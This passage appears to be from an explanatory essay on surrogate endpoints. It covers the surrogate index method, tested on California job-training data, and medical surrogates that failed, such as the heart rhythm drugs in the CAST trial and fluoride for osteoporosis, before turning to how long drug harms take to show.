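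Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues describe a similar case in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023). A change greatly increases viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among people close to leaving. They consider a milder version of the problem very common. People with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so a company that uses ordinary records to estimate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention will overestimate the effect.

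### How a surrogate index works

Someone who had measured both the leaves and the roots would have predicted the harvest better. But measurements can conflict, and then the overseer has to decide how much weight to give each. Researchers often do this informally, by playing down early results that are not statistically significant and judging the rest by eye. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as a working paper in 2019) replaces that judgement with a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-run outcome calculated from several early measurements.

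The method combines two sets of data. An experimental sample records who received the treatment and their early measurements, but it is too recent to contain the final outcome. An observational sample, usually older, contains the early measurements and the final outcome but need not record who received any treatment. Both may also include pre-treatment characteristics, $X$, such as age and education.

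Suppose a school district randomly assigns some pupils to smaller classes and wants to know how many more of them will finish school. Analysts first take the older records and estimate how graduation depends on test scores. They might find that each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with 1 percentage point. They then use this equation to predict the chance of graduation for every pupil in the experiment, from that pupil's own scores. Finally, they subtract the average prediction in ordinary classes from the average prediction in small ones. If small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ percentage points. With a linear equation, the whole procedure reduces to

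$$\hat\tau = \hat\gamma_1 \Delta S_1 + \hat\gamma_2 \Delta S_2 + \dots,$$

where $\Delta S_j$ is the treatment's effect on measurement $j$ and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the weight that the older records give it.

The result equals the true long-run effect, apart from sampling error, if three assumptions hold. The first is that the treatment is unconfounded, meaning that after accounting for $X$, nothing that affects the outcomes also influenced who received the treatment in the experiment. Random assignment guarantees this.

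The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of measurements. Among pupils with the same scores and the same $X$, those from small classes must be as likely to graduate as the others. The assumption would fail if small classes also taught pupils persistence that doesn't show up in their test scores. Adding measurements makes the assumption more plausible, because each one may capture another way the treatment affects the outcome.

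Comparability requires that a pupil in the experiment have the same chance of graduating as a pupil in the older records with the same scores and $X$. Earlier work on surrogates had relied on this assumption without stating it. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how it can fail. If the older records come from informative advertisements, people who click are often interested in buying, so clicks predict purchases. If a new advertisement attracts clicks with a misleading headline, those clicks no longer predict purchases.

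### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a randomised trial whose final outcomes were already known. The research organisation MDRC had run the trial in several Californian counties to evaluate GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped people on welfare to find work. Researchers later obtained nine years of quarterly employment and earnings records for participants in four of the counties. Riverside, the most celebrated site, urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

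The researchers treated Riverside's 4,405 treated participants and 1,040 controls as a new experiment whose final outcomes were still unknown. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older records, ignoring who had received the programme there. They predicted each Riverside participant's average employment over all 36 quarters from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They then compared the predicted effect with the actual one, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the average employment rate (standard error 1.2).

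The estimates below are in percentage points. The second column shows the effect up to that time, which an overseer would report if they assumed that early results will last.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

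With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year figure. It was also close for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. Extrapolating the early effect from the same six quarters would have been badly wrong, giving 11.7 points, and that method needed more than six years of data to come within two standard errors of the truth. The index did better because it drew on records from other counties, which showed how well early employment tends to predict employment over the following years.

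This is an impressive result, but the target was easier than it may sound, because the index predicted a nine-year average that includes the first six quarters. Based on calculations from the published figures, those quarters account for about 30% of the total effect, and the effect averaged only about 2 percentage points over the last three years. A correct estimate of the nine-year average would therefore greatly overstate the programme's benefit remaining at the end.

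Hotz, Imbens and Klerman had already documented this fade-out in a 2006 reanalysis of GAIN, the source of Athey and colleagues' data. Riverside's effects were large at first and then declined. Pushing people into work was more effective than training in the short term, but training became relatively more effective over time. An official comparing the approaches after a year or two would have had good evidence for Riverside's and might have closed programmes whose benefits took longer to appear. Athey and colleagues report that a single index also accurately predicted how long-term effects differed between the sites, which is more useful to such an official than an accurate average for one site.

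Because the researchers had the final outcomes, they could also test the assumptions. To test surrogacy, they checked whether the programme still predicted nine-year employment among Riverside participants with the same early records. With one quarter of data, it still predicted a difference of 5.2 percentage points. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

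The evidence for comparability was weaker. With six quarters of data, the employment rate over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early records and characteristics. That gap was three times its standard error, and it was larger still with twelve quarters of data. The index still worked because the gap was uniform. A uniform gap makes the predictions for treated and untreated people too high by the same amount, so the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. A gap that varied with people's early records would not cancel, and the method does not guarantee that the gap will be uniform in other cases.

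### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

A test using Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people, was less encouraging. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, randomly split the participants in the programme's randomised evaluation into two halves, so the halves were comparable by design. They hid the final outcome in one half and the treatment in the other. The surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the outcome was weekly earnings in the fourth. In the experiment, Job Corps raised those earnings by $15.30 a week. The standard surrogate index predicted less than half of that, $7.05, even though it used data from the two years just before the outcome.

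Hung and Chen attribute the error to ability, a hidden common cause of early and later earnings. Participants earn less at first because they are training instead of working, but they earn more later. In the records, however, low early earnings predict low later earnings, because more able people earn more in both periods. The index therefore gives the programme a lower score for reducing early earnings. It can't distinguish people who earn little because they are training from people who earn little because they have trouble finding work.

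Their remedy uses two proxies, which are measurements that contain indirect information about the hidden cause. In this case the proxies were whether a person held a GED certificate, the American equivalent of a high-school diploma, and whether English was their first language. Adding the proxies to the standard index as ordinary variables barely helped, moving the estimate from $7.05 to $7.30. A certificate is only a rough sign of ability, so a regression gives it too little weight. Hung and Chen instead look for a function $h$ of the certificate $C$, the surrogates and the other characteristics that satisfies

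$$E[Y \mid L, S, X] = E[h(C, S, X) \mid L, S, X],$$

where $L$ is first language. Roughly speaking, the language variable reveals how much of ability the certificate fails to capture, and $h$ corrects for it. The analyst then uses $h$ in place of the ordinary prediction. The new estimate was $16.43, close to the experiment's.

The estimate was also much less certain. Its standard error was $7.92, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The method relaxes the assumption that no hidden cause affects both the surrogates and the outcome. It still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, so it would not have detected the fertiliser's damage to the roots. The proxies must also meet conditions that nobody can fully check. For example, the certificate must be related to early earnings only through ability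 and the other recorded characteristics, which is doubtful if employers prefer applicants who hold a certificate.

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, deal with a different problem. An internet company can't observe how satisfied a customer is, but it can observe hundreds of rough indications, such as clicks, purchases and time on the site. Suppose that satisfaction is the true surrogate, that it varies between customers with variance $\sigma_S^2$, and that each of $k$ measurements equals satisfaction plus an independent error with variance $\sigma_E^2$. A regression on these measurements recovers only a fraction of the true effect,

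$$\frac{k\sigma_S^2}{k\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

If the error is as large as the real variation, one measurement recovers half of the effect, ten recover 91% and thirty recover 97%. The errors average out, so a company should use all its measurements instead of picking the few that correlate best with the outcome. Ordinary regression becomes unstable with so many correlated measurements, so Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. This reduces random error but biases the estimate a little further towards zero.

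They also applied ridge regression to GAIN, this time to predict the effect on employment in the final year alone. The estimate came closer to the truth as they increased the early data from 16 quarters to 32, although at 32 they were using eight years of data to predict the ninth. Adding earnings and welfare receipt to the employment data brought the estimate closer again.

More measurements help only if their errors are at least partly independent. If clicks and purchases all rise before Christmas, averaging hundreds of these measurements won't remove the Christmas effect. The method also still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the hidden surrogates. A redesign that annoys customers without affecting any of the measurements would still look good.

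Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments to avoid bias from hidden common causes, such as users' free time. A company that has run many randomised experiments can compare how much each one changed viewing with how much it changed subscriptions. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in free time between the groups, but these differences affect both viewing and subscriptions, which can create a false relationship between them. The method therefore splits each experiment's users into parts and compares the change in viewing in one part with the change in subscriptions in another.

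This approach can allow for effects that bypass the main surrogate if some other early measurement reflects them. But it requires assuming, roughly, that an hour of viewing is worth the same to everyone, or at least that its value is unrelated to how people respond to the changes. The redesign with the 0.28-month loss violates that assumption. The method also requires many old experiments with known long-run results, which internet companies may have but most other organisations do not.

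### Precise and wrong

A narrow confidence interval can make an early estimate look more reliable than it is. In the first row of the GAIN table, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 percentage points from one quarter of data, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7, but the true effect was 6.4.

The interval is narrow because predicted employment leaves out the variation that the surrogates don't explain. Actual employment over nine years depends on illness, layoffs, children and much else, which makes each group's average uncertain. Predictions vary much less from person to person, so their average is more stable. Athey and colleagues prove that, when their assumptions hold and the older records are plentiful, the index estimates the effect more precisely than the final outcome would.

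When the assumptions fail, the estimate is just as precise, but it measures the treatment's effect on the index instead of the long-run outcome, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. A poor set of surrogates may even produce a smaller standard error than a good one. If early data explain little about the outcome, the predictions hardly differ between people, so both the estimated effect and its standard error shrink. In Riverside, the standard error rose from 0.3 with one quarter of data to 0.6 with six, while the estimate became far more accurate.

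Analysts can report how much their estimate depends on the assumptions. Since an employment rate can't go below 0 or above 100%, Athey and colleagues could calculate the widest range of effects consistent with their data. With six quarters of data, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points if they assumed only comparability, and from −7.6 to 19.4 if they assumed only surrogacy. The data alone could not show whether the programme raised or lowered employment, so the accurate estimate of 6.1 points depended heavily on the assumptions. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) offer an intermediate option in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*. They keep comparability and derive the range of long-run effects that remains possible when analysts don't know how strongly the treatment and the outcome are related among people with the same surrogates.

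Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two samples could contradict the assumptions, because nobody in either sample has both a known treatment and a known final outcome. To test the assumptions, someone has to wait for the final outcomes in at least a few cases. The test in Riverside was possible only because researchers had tracked participants for nine years.

Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices, which would record how many early measurements were enough to predict the long-run effects of each kind of programme. If six quarters of data are enough for many job-training programmes, officials could judge the next one after six quarters. This seems the best way to use completed studies, but Job Corps shows that researchers would have to define each kind of programme carefully. It too offered job training, and its evaluators recorded the same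 employment and earnings measures, yet two full years of those records missed more than half of the effect on earnings. As Prentice pointed out, a surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another that acts differently.

Someone overseeing a new kind of programme can at least test an index in stages, by using first-year results to predict third-year results and then checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, that is a good reason to stop trusting the index, but a correct prediction is weaker evidence that the index can predict ninth-year results, because benefits such as those of GAIN's training sites may still be developing in the third year.

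## How well have surrogate endpoints predicted benefit in medicine?

Drug regulators have relied on surrogate endpoints for decades, so researchers can now compare many of them with deaths, fractures and other outcomes that matter to patients. The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. Many heart attack survivors have extra beats, which are early contractions of the heart's lower chambers, and frequent extra beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. In the 1980s, American physicians began prescribing two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats very effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for serious heart rhythm disturbances (arrhythmias).

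Physicians also gave the drugs to people with milder arrhythmias. They reasoned that if extra beats often precede sudden death, removing the beats should prevent some deaths. DeMets and Friedman recall in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this belief was widespread, even though earlier trials had not shown that such drugs saved lives.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

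The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. From June 1987, the investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had arrhythmias with few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine. If a drug suppressed at least 80% of a patient's arrhythmia, the patient entered the main trial and was randomly assigned to that drug or an identical-looking placebo.

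The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the main trial. The design also favoured the drugs by leaving out patients who could not tolerate them or whose arrhythmias got worse. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They also planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. An independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning threshold for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

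The board saw its first results in September 1988, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were about 5% of the deaths the investigators expected in the full trial, so the board decided to wait and chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs. In hindsight, the reported difference had already crossed the threshold for harm. But some deaths had not yet reached the database, and the complete figures for that date were 10 and 22, a difference that would not have crossed it.

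By April 1989 the difference was much clearer, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The trial had seen only 15% of the expected events. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
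| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final count, which included late reports, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died or been resuscitated after cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Moricizine works differently, and the results at that point slightly favoured it, so the trial continued with that drug alone. The investigators also added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first tried the drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board stopped that trial too, in 1991.

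CAST is a real case of the surrogate paradox, and other early measurements would not have revealed the harm. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), a summary of the final results, the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. Physicians would have been unlikely to notice the harm in their own practice. At the trial's death rates, a physician who treated 30 such patients for ten months would have lost two or three, compared with one if none had taken the drugs.

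Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them when the news broke. If all of them had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have killed about 9,400 of them in ten months. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for signs of these deaths in national death rates from coronary disease. The rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, while sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed, and the researchers ruled out an excess of 6,000 or more deaths a year.

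Physicians also prescribed the drugs for other rhythm disorders, so many users were unlike the trial's patients, which probably explains part of the difference. The drugs could still have caused several hundred deaths a year without anyone noticing in the national figures. Finding the danger to heart attack survivors took a randomised trial, because those figures would never have shown it.

### Denser bones and more fractures

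A surrogate can fail even when it seems to measure the disease itself, as bone density did with fluoride. Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, and fluoride makes them denser. Physicians used it as a treatment for more than 30 years, according to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) combined 11 randomised trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised bone density in the lower spine by 16% more than the control treatment had. But the women who took it were 1.85 times as likely to have a new fracture outside the spine (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.50). One explanation is that the new bone is dense but weak.

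A two-year trial could have missed this harm. At two years, the estimated relative risk of these fractures was 1.2, with an interval from 0.68 to 2.10, which includes both a substantial benefit and a doubling of the risk.

### Approval before the outcome is known

Despite such failures, regulators have reasons to use surrogates. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a route called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company may sell its drug once it has shown an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If it doesn't, or if the company delays too long, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and can force it to if it refuses.

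In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues tallied all 278 accelerated approvals by their status at the end of 2021. A drug can appear more than once because the FDA approves each use separately.

| Period of approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 |
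| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 |

The authors, who work for the drug company Amgen, consider the programme largely successful. The older approvals are the best evidence for this view, since nearly all of them have been resolved. Of the 111 approvals in the first two decades, the FDA converted 79%, and 16% were withdrawn. Most of the recent approvals were still pending, but 77 of the pending approvals across both periods had been on the market for less than 3.2 years, the median time to conversion.

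That median leaves out every drug whose benefit is still undecided, so it understates how long confirmation usually takes. The apparent speedup in withdrawals has a similar problem. The median time to withdrawal fell from about ten years for older approvals to 3.5 years for those granted since 2012. But by the end of 2021, no drug approved since 2012 had been on the market much more than nine years, so the slowest withdrawals could not yet have happened.

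Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, included pending cases when they estimated the time to conversion. The median was 53 months for 57 uses outside cancer, approved between 1992 and 2018. Confirmatory trials failed to verify a benefit for eight of the 57 uses. Some of these drugs had other, successful trials, but they found only one withdrawal that resulted from a failed trial, 136 months after approval. Another of the eight uses was hydroxyprogesterone caproate for preventing premature birth. The drug failed in a trial with 1,740 participants, and the FDA did not finish withdrawing it until 2023, 12 years after approving it.

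Congress tried to reduce such delays with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Starting the trial before approval helps with recruitment, because once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Beakes-Read and colleagues list five cases in which a drug remained on the market after failing to confirm a benefit. In three of them, the explanation was trouble finding participants or a change in other treatments that made the trial impractical. But the law does not require confirmatory trials to measure survival or another final outcome, and many have not done so.

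### Confirming one surrogate with another

Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, studied 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, 28 of them for cancer. For 23 of the 38, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. By the end of 2020, the FDA had converted 22 of the accelerated approvals to regular approval, and confirmatory trials had reported positive results for 19 of those drugs. But for 14 of the 19, those trials relied on surrogates, so at most five drugs had a positive trial that measured how well or how long patients lived.

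Conversion is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Depending on the surrogate, it may mean only that a larger trial found the same early effect as the first one. That makes it less likely that the effect was due to chance, but it doesn't show that the effect leads to the benefit patients want.

Cancer drugs accounted for 83% of accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2021. Their usual surrogates are response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) describes what happened to 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, randomised trials had shown that 5 of them lengthened life, which is 14% of all 36 drugs, or 22% of the 23 with known results. Another 18 had failed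 to improve survival in later trials, and the effect of the remaining 13 was still unknown. Skydel and colleagues cite a similar figure, that one in five cancer drugs with accelerated approval improved survival in confirmatory trials.

Traditional approval often relies on surrogates too, and the company then usually has no duty to run a trial confirming the drug's benefits. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) found 194 cancer approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, 105 of them traditional. In 64 of the 194, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. Only 3 of those 64 surrogates had a consistently high correlation with survival, and 39 had no documented correlation.

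### No benefit shown, or shown to have no benefit?

Of the 36 cancer drugs, 31 had no demonstrated benefit, but they were not necessarily all useless. The effects of 13 were unknown because nobody had produced evidence either way. Similarly, 16 of Skydel and colleagues' 38 drugs had not been converted, but only 3 of them had trials that found no benefit. For another 12, the trials were unfinished or had no reported results, and the remaining drug had a positive result.

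Even a completed trial that finds no benefit may not rule one out. In the fluoride trials, the relative risk of new spinal fractures after four years was 0.9, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.14. The trials did not show that fluoride protects the spine, but they could not rule out a 29% reduction in risk. For other fractures, the whole interval lay above 1, so the trials did show harm.

Survival is also hard to measure fairly in some cancers. Patients who live for years after a trial may receive several other treatments, which can dilute a real difference between the groups (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022, *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data*). A drug that doesn't lengthen life may still make it better, so Kemp and Prasad looked at quality of life for the 18 drugs that had failed to improve survival. One drug improved it, 2 made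 it worse, 6 made no statistically significant difference and 4 had mixed results. There was no evidence for the other 5.

Kemp and Prasad conclude that 17 of the 36 drugs had no clear benefit for either survival or quality of life. That is accurate, but for 9 of the 17 the evidence on quality of life was mixed or missing. An agency considering whether to withdraw such a drug has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Since many cancer drugs have serious side effects, it seems reasonable for the company to bear it, especially if it has had several years to run the trial.

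Bevacizumab is a clearer case. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because adding it to another drug lengthened progression-free survival by 5.9 months. Later trials found much more toxicity and no improvement in overall survival or quality of life, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011. The trials may not have ruled out every small benefit, but they removed the reason for accepting the side effects.

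### Surrogates that held up

Some surrogates have worked well. One is the amount of HIV in the blood, which reliably predicts how fast the infection progresses and the risk of AIDS (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*). The virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the main route to the final outcome. In Omae and colleagues' data, 75% of confirmatory trials of HIV drugs again used laboratory measurements. This is much easier to defend for HIV than for most cancers, because the HIV surrogate had already proved reliable.

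A surrogate needs more than a plausible biological explanation, which physicians also had for extra heartbeats. Ayupova and colleagues contrast two kinds of cholesterol that both predict heart disease. Lowering LDL, the "bad" kind, is an accepted surrogate for preventing heart attacks, but drugs that raise HDL, the "good" kind, have not consistently reduced the risk.

Blood pressure has stronger support as a surrogate because many large randomised trials have measured strokes and deaths as well as blood pressure. Drugs that lower it in different ways prevent strokes, so the benefit is unlikely to come from an effect peculiar to one drug.

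Researchers can test a surrogate by collecting many randomised trials that measured both it and the final outcome. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the final outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is a good guide to its effect on the outcome. This test is stricter than checking whether patients with better surrogate measurements live longer. Extra heartbeats would have passed that weaker test, even though they were a poor surrogate.

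In colon cancer, one surrogate for overall survival is disease-free survival, the time after surgery until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Kemp and Prasad report that across 15 trials, treatments' effects on disease-free survival accounted for about 90% of the variation in their effects on overall survival ($R^2 = 0.9$). Most cancer surrogates do worse. In a systematic review they cite, only 15 of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival had a correlation of at least 0.85, and 34 had a correlation of 0.7 or less, which means the surrogate explained at most 49% of the variation.

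These tests also have limits. Only 5 of 36 studies that pooled trials in this way were based on a search for all the relevant evidence, published and unpublished. Those 5 searches found 684 trials, but only 352 yielded usable data. The tests can't help a regulator judge the first treatment of a new kind, because there are no earlier trials to pool.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for final outcomes can also harm patients. Trapani and colleagues cite a study in which a third of the drugs received their first approval, based on a surrogate, at least four years before anyone published evidence on survival. A patient with advanced cancer may not live that long. If the FDA had waited for survival data on the 36 cancer drugs, it would have spared patients many drugs that did not help them live longer, but it would also have delayed the five that did. We can't weigh these effects by counting drugs,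 because the benefit of one very effective drug may outweigh the harm and expense of several ineffective ones.

Surrogate endpoints do not always save much time. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for the same type of advanced breast cancer. Their manufacturer tested T-DM1 for its effect on survival in patients whose cancer had already resisted treatment, and tested pertuzumab for its effect on progression-free survival in newly diagnosed patients. The pertuzumab trial took 40 months from enrolment to results, only a few months less than the T-DM1 trial, because its patients were at an earlier stage and even progression took a long time to occur. Kemp and Prasad suggest that companies may use surrogates to reach a larger market rather than to get results sooner.

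They propose accepting surrogates that have predicted benefits well in earlier trials, and accepting unproven ones only for rare or dire conditions with few treatments. In both cases, they want the confirmatory trial to have recruited all its patients before the FDA approves the drug. This would delay some good drugs, though by less than waiting for the final results would, and make it much more likely that those results eventually arrive.

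### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The most prominent current dispute concerns amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In June 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Biogen's aducanumab because it cleared these plaques. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the drug in 2019 when it seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found slower mental decline in one trial but not in the other. Omae and colleagues call plaque reduction an unvalidated surrogate and note the controversy over the drug's risks and high cost. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial, so it is still not known whether the drug benefits patients.

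Other drugs of the same type have since supplied better evidence. In *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) argue that plaque reduction predicts a benefit in people who already have symptoms. Several of them work for Biogen, which also helped develop one of these drugs, lecanemab. Chen and colleagues point out that early antibodies that barely changed the plaques did not slow the disease. Lecanemab and donanemab clear plaques effectively, and both slowed decline in large trials. The FDA gave them traditional approval in 2023 and 2024.

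The results for gantenerumab are harder to interpret. It also reduced plaques, but its two large trials failed in 2022. Chen and colleagues count this as support for the surrogate, because the amount of plaque removed and the small clinical effect fit the pattern from other drugs. That argument is fair if removing less plaque reliably brings less benefit. But if both successful and failed trials count in favour of a surrogate, its defenders should say in advance how much benefit they expect from a given amount of plaque removal, and what result would change their minds.

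The size of the benefit is also disputed. In lecanemab's large trial, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning. Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice such a difference, while supporters hope it will grow over time. A brain scan showing that the plaques have gone can't settle this dispute, and it doesn't account for the drugs' risks, such as swelling and bleeding in the brain.

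Surrogates are most appealing in Alzheimer's trials that enroll people without symptoms, because plaques build up over decades and a trial might have to run for many years before participants' memory declined. In 2024, the FDA issued draft guidance that would allow trials at the earliest stage of the disease to use biological measurements as their main outcome. The successful trials of lecanemab and donanemab enrolled people who already had symptoms, so they provide only indirect evidence that clearing plaques before symptoms appear will prevent dementia.

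## How long do harms take to show?

After an average of only ten months of follow-up, investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that two heart drugs were killing patients. That is unusually fast. The deaths came soon after patients began taking the drugs, and the investigators were already counting deaths among those patients and had a placebo group for comparison.

Harms take longer to find when one of these conditions is missing. A disease may take years to develop. It may be so rare that no trial is large enough to include a case, or so common anyway that nobody suspects the drug. The harm may fall on people nobody is monitoring, as when the apple grower's nitrogen runs into a neighbour's pond. The people best placed to notice a harm may also have reasons not to look for it.

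### Rare harms and common harms

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them develops liver failure. If each person's risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no one in a drug trial has liver failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3 divided by the number of people in the trial, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, 1,000 of them could have liver failure.

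The main trials behind American drug approvals mostly enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news service MDedge. If 500 of those patients take the drug and none has liver failure, the risk could still be 1 in 167. A six-month trial would also miss a disease that takes two years to develop.

The rule of three works for diseases that hardly anyone would have without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so investigators have to compare two groups. To detect a rise in the yearly risk from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

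$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, where 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for 5% significance and 80% power. A rise from 1% to 1.5% requires about 7,700 people in each group, or 15,400 in all, followed for a year. The investigators would expect roughly 77 events in one group and 116 in the other. This drug harms 5 people in every 1,000 each year, five times the risk in the liver example, and yet the trial has to be five times as large. If the drug raised the risk only to 1.25%, each group would need about 28,000 people.

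### A rare cancer in the next generation

For decades, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston linked it to clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix, in the women's daughters. According to *Cancer of the vagina*, the daughters had been exposed during the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, and most were between 14 and 22 when diagnosed.

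Herbst's group worked backwards from the cancer, comparing eight young patients with 32 other women, each born within days of a patient at the same hospital. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Forty people were enough because the cancer was almost unknown at that age, so nearly every case had to have an unusual cause.

Following exposed daughters from birth would have been a much less efficient way to find the harm. *Clear Cell Adenocarcinoma of Uterine Cervix* estimates that about 1.6 in every 1,000 exposed women develop the cancer by age 39. Researchers who followed 1,000 exposed women to that age would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no cases. Doctors also had little reason to follow the daughters, because their patients were the mothers. A doctor who checked on the mother and the newborn would have found nothing wrong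 with either.

The harm was easier to recognise because it was unusual. DES also slightly raises the daughters' risk of breast cancer, but that cancer is common, so a few extra cases would not have surprised a Boston gynaecologist.

Researchers are still working out the full effect. A 2017 review of 420 cases of the rare cancer found a small second peak at age 42. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries covering the American population to compare women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, with women born earlier. It found higher rates among the DES-era women as they aged. This comparison is crude because most women born in those years were never exposed, but it may be the best available, since nobody listed the drug's users at the time.

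### More of a common event

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach. More than 80 million people used it between May 1999 and September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common among the older people who tend to need painkillers for arthritis.

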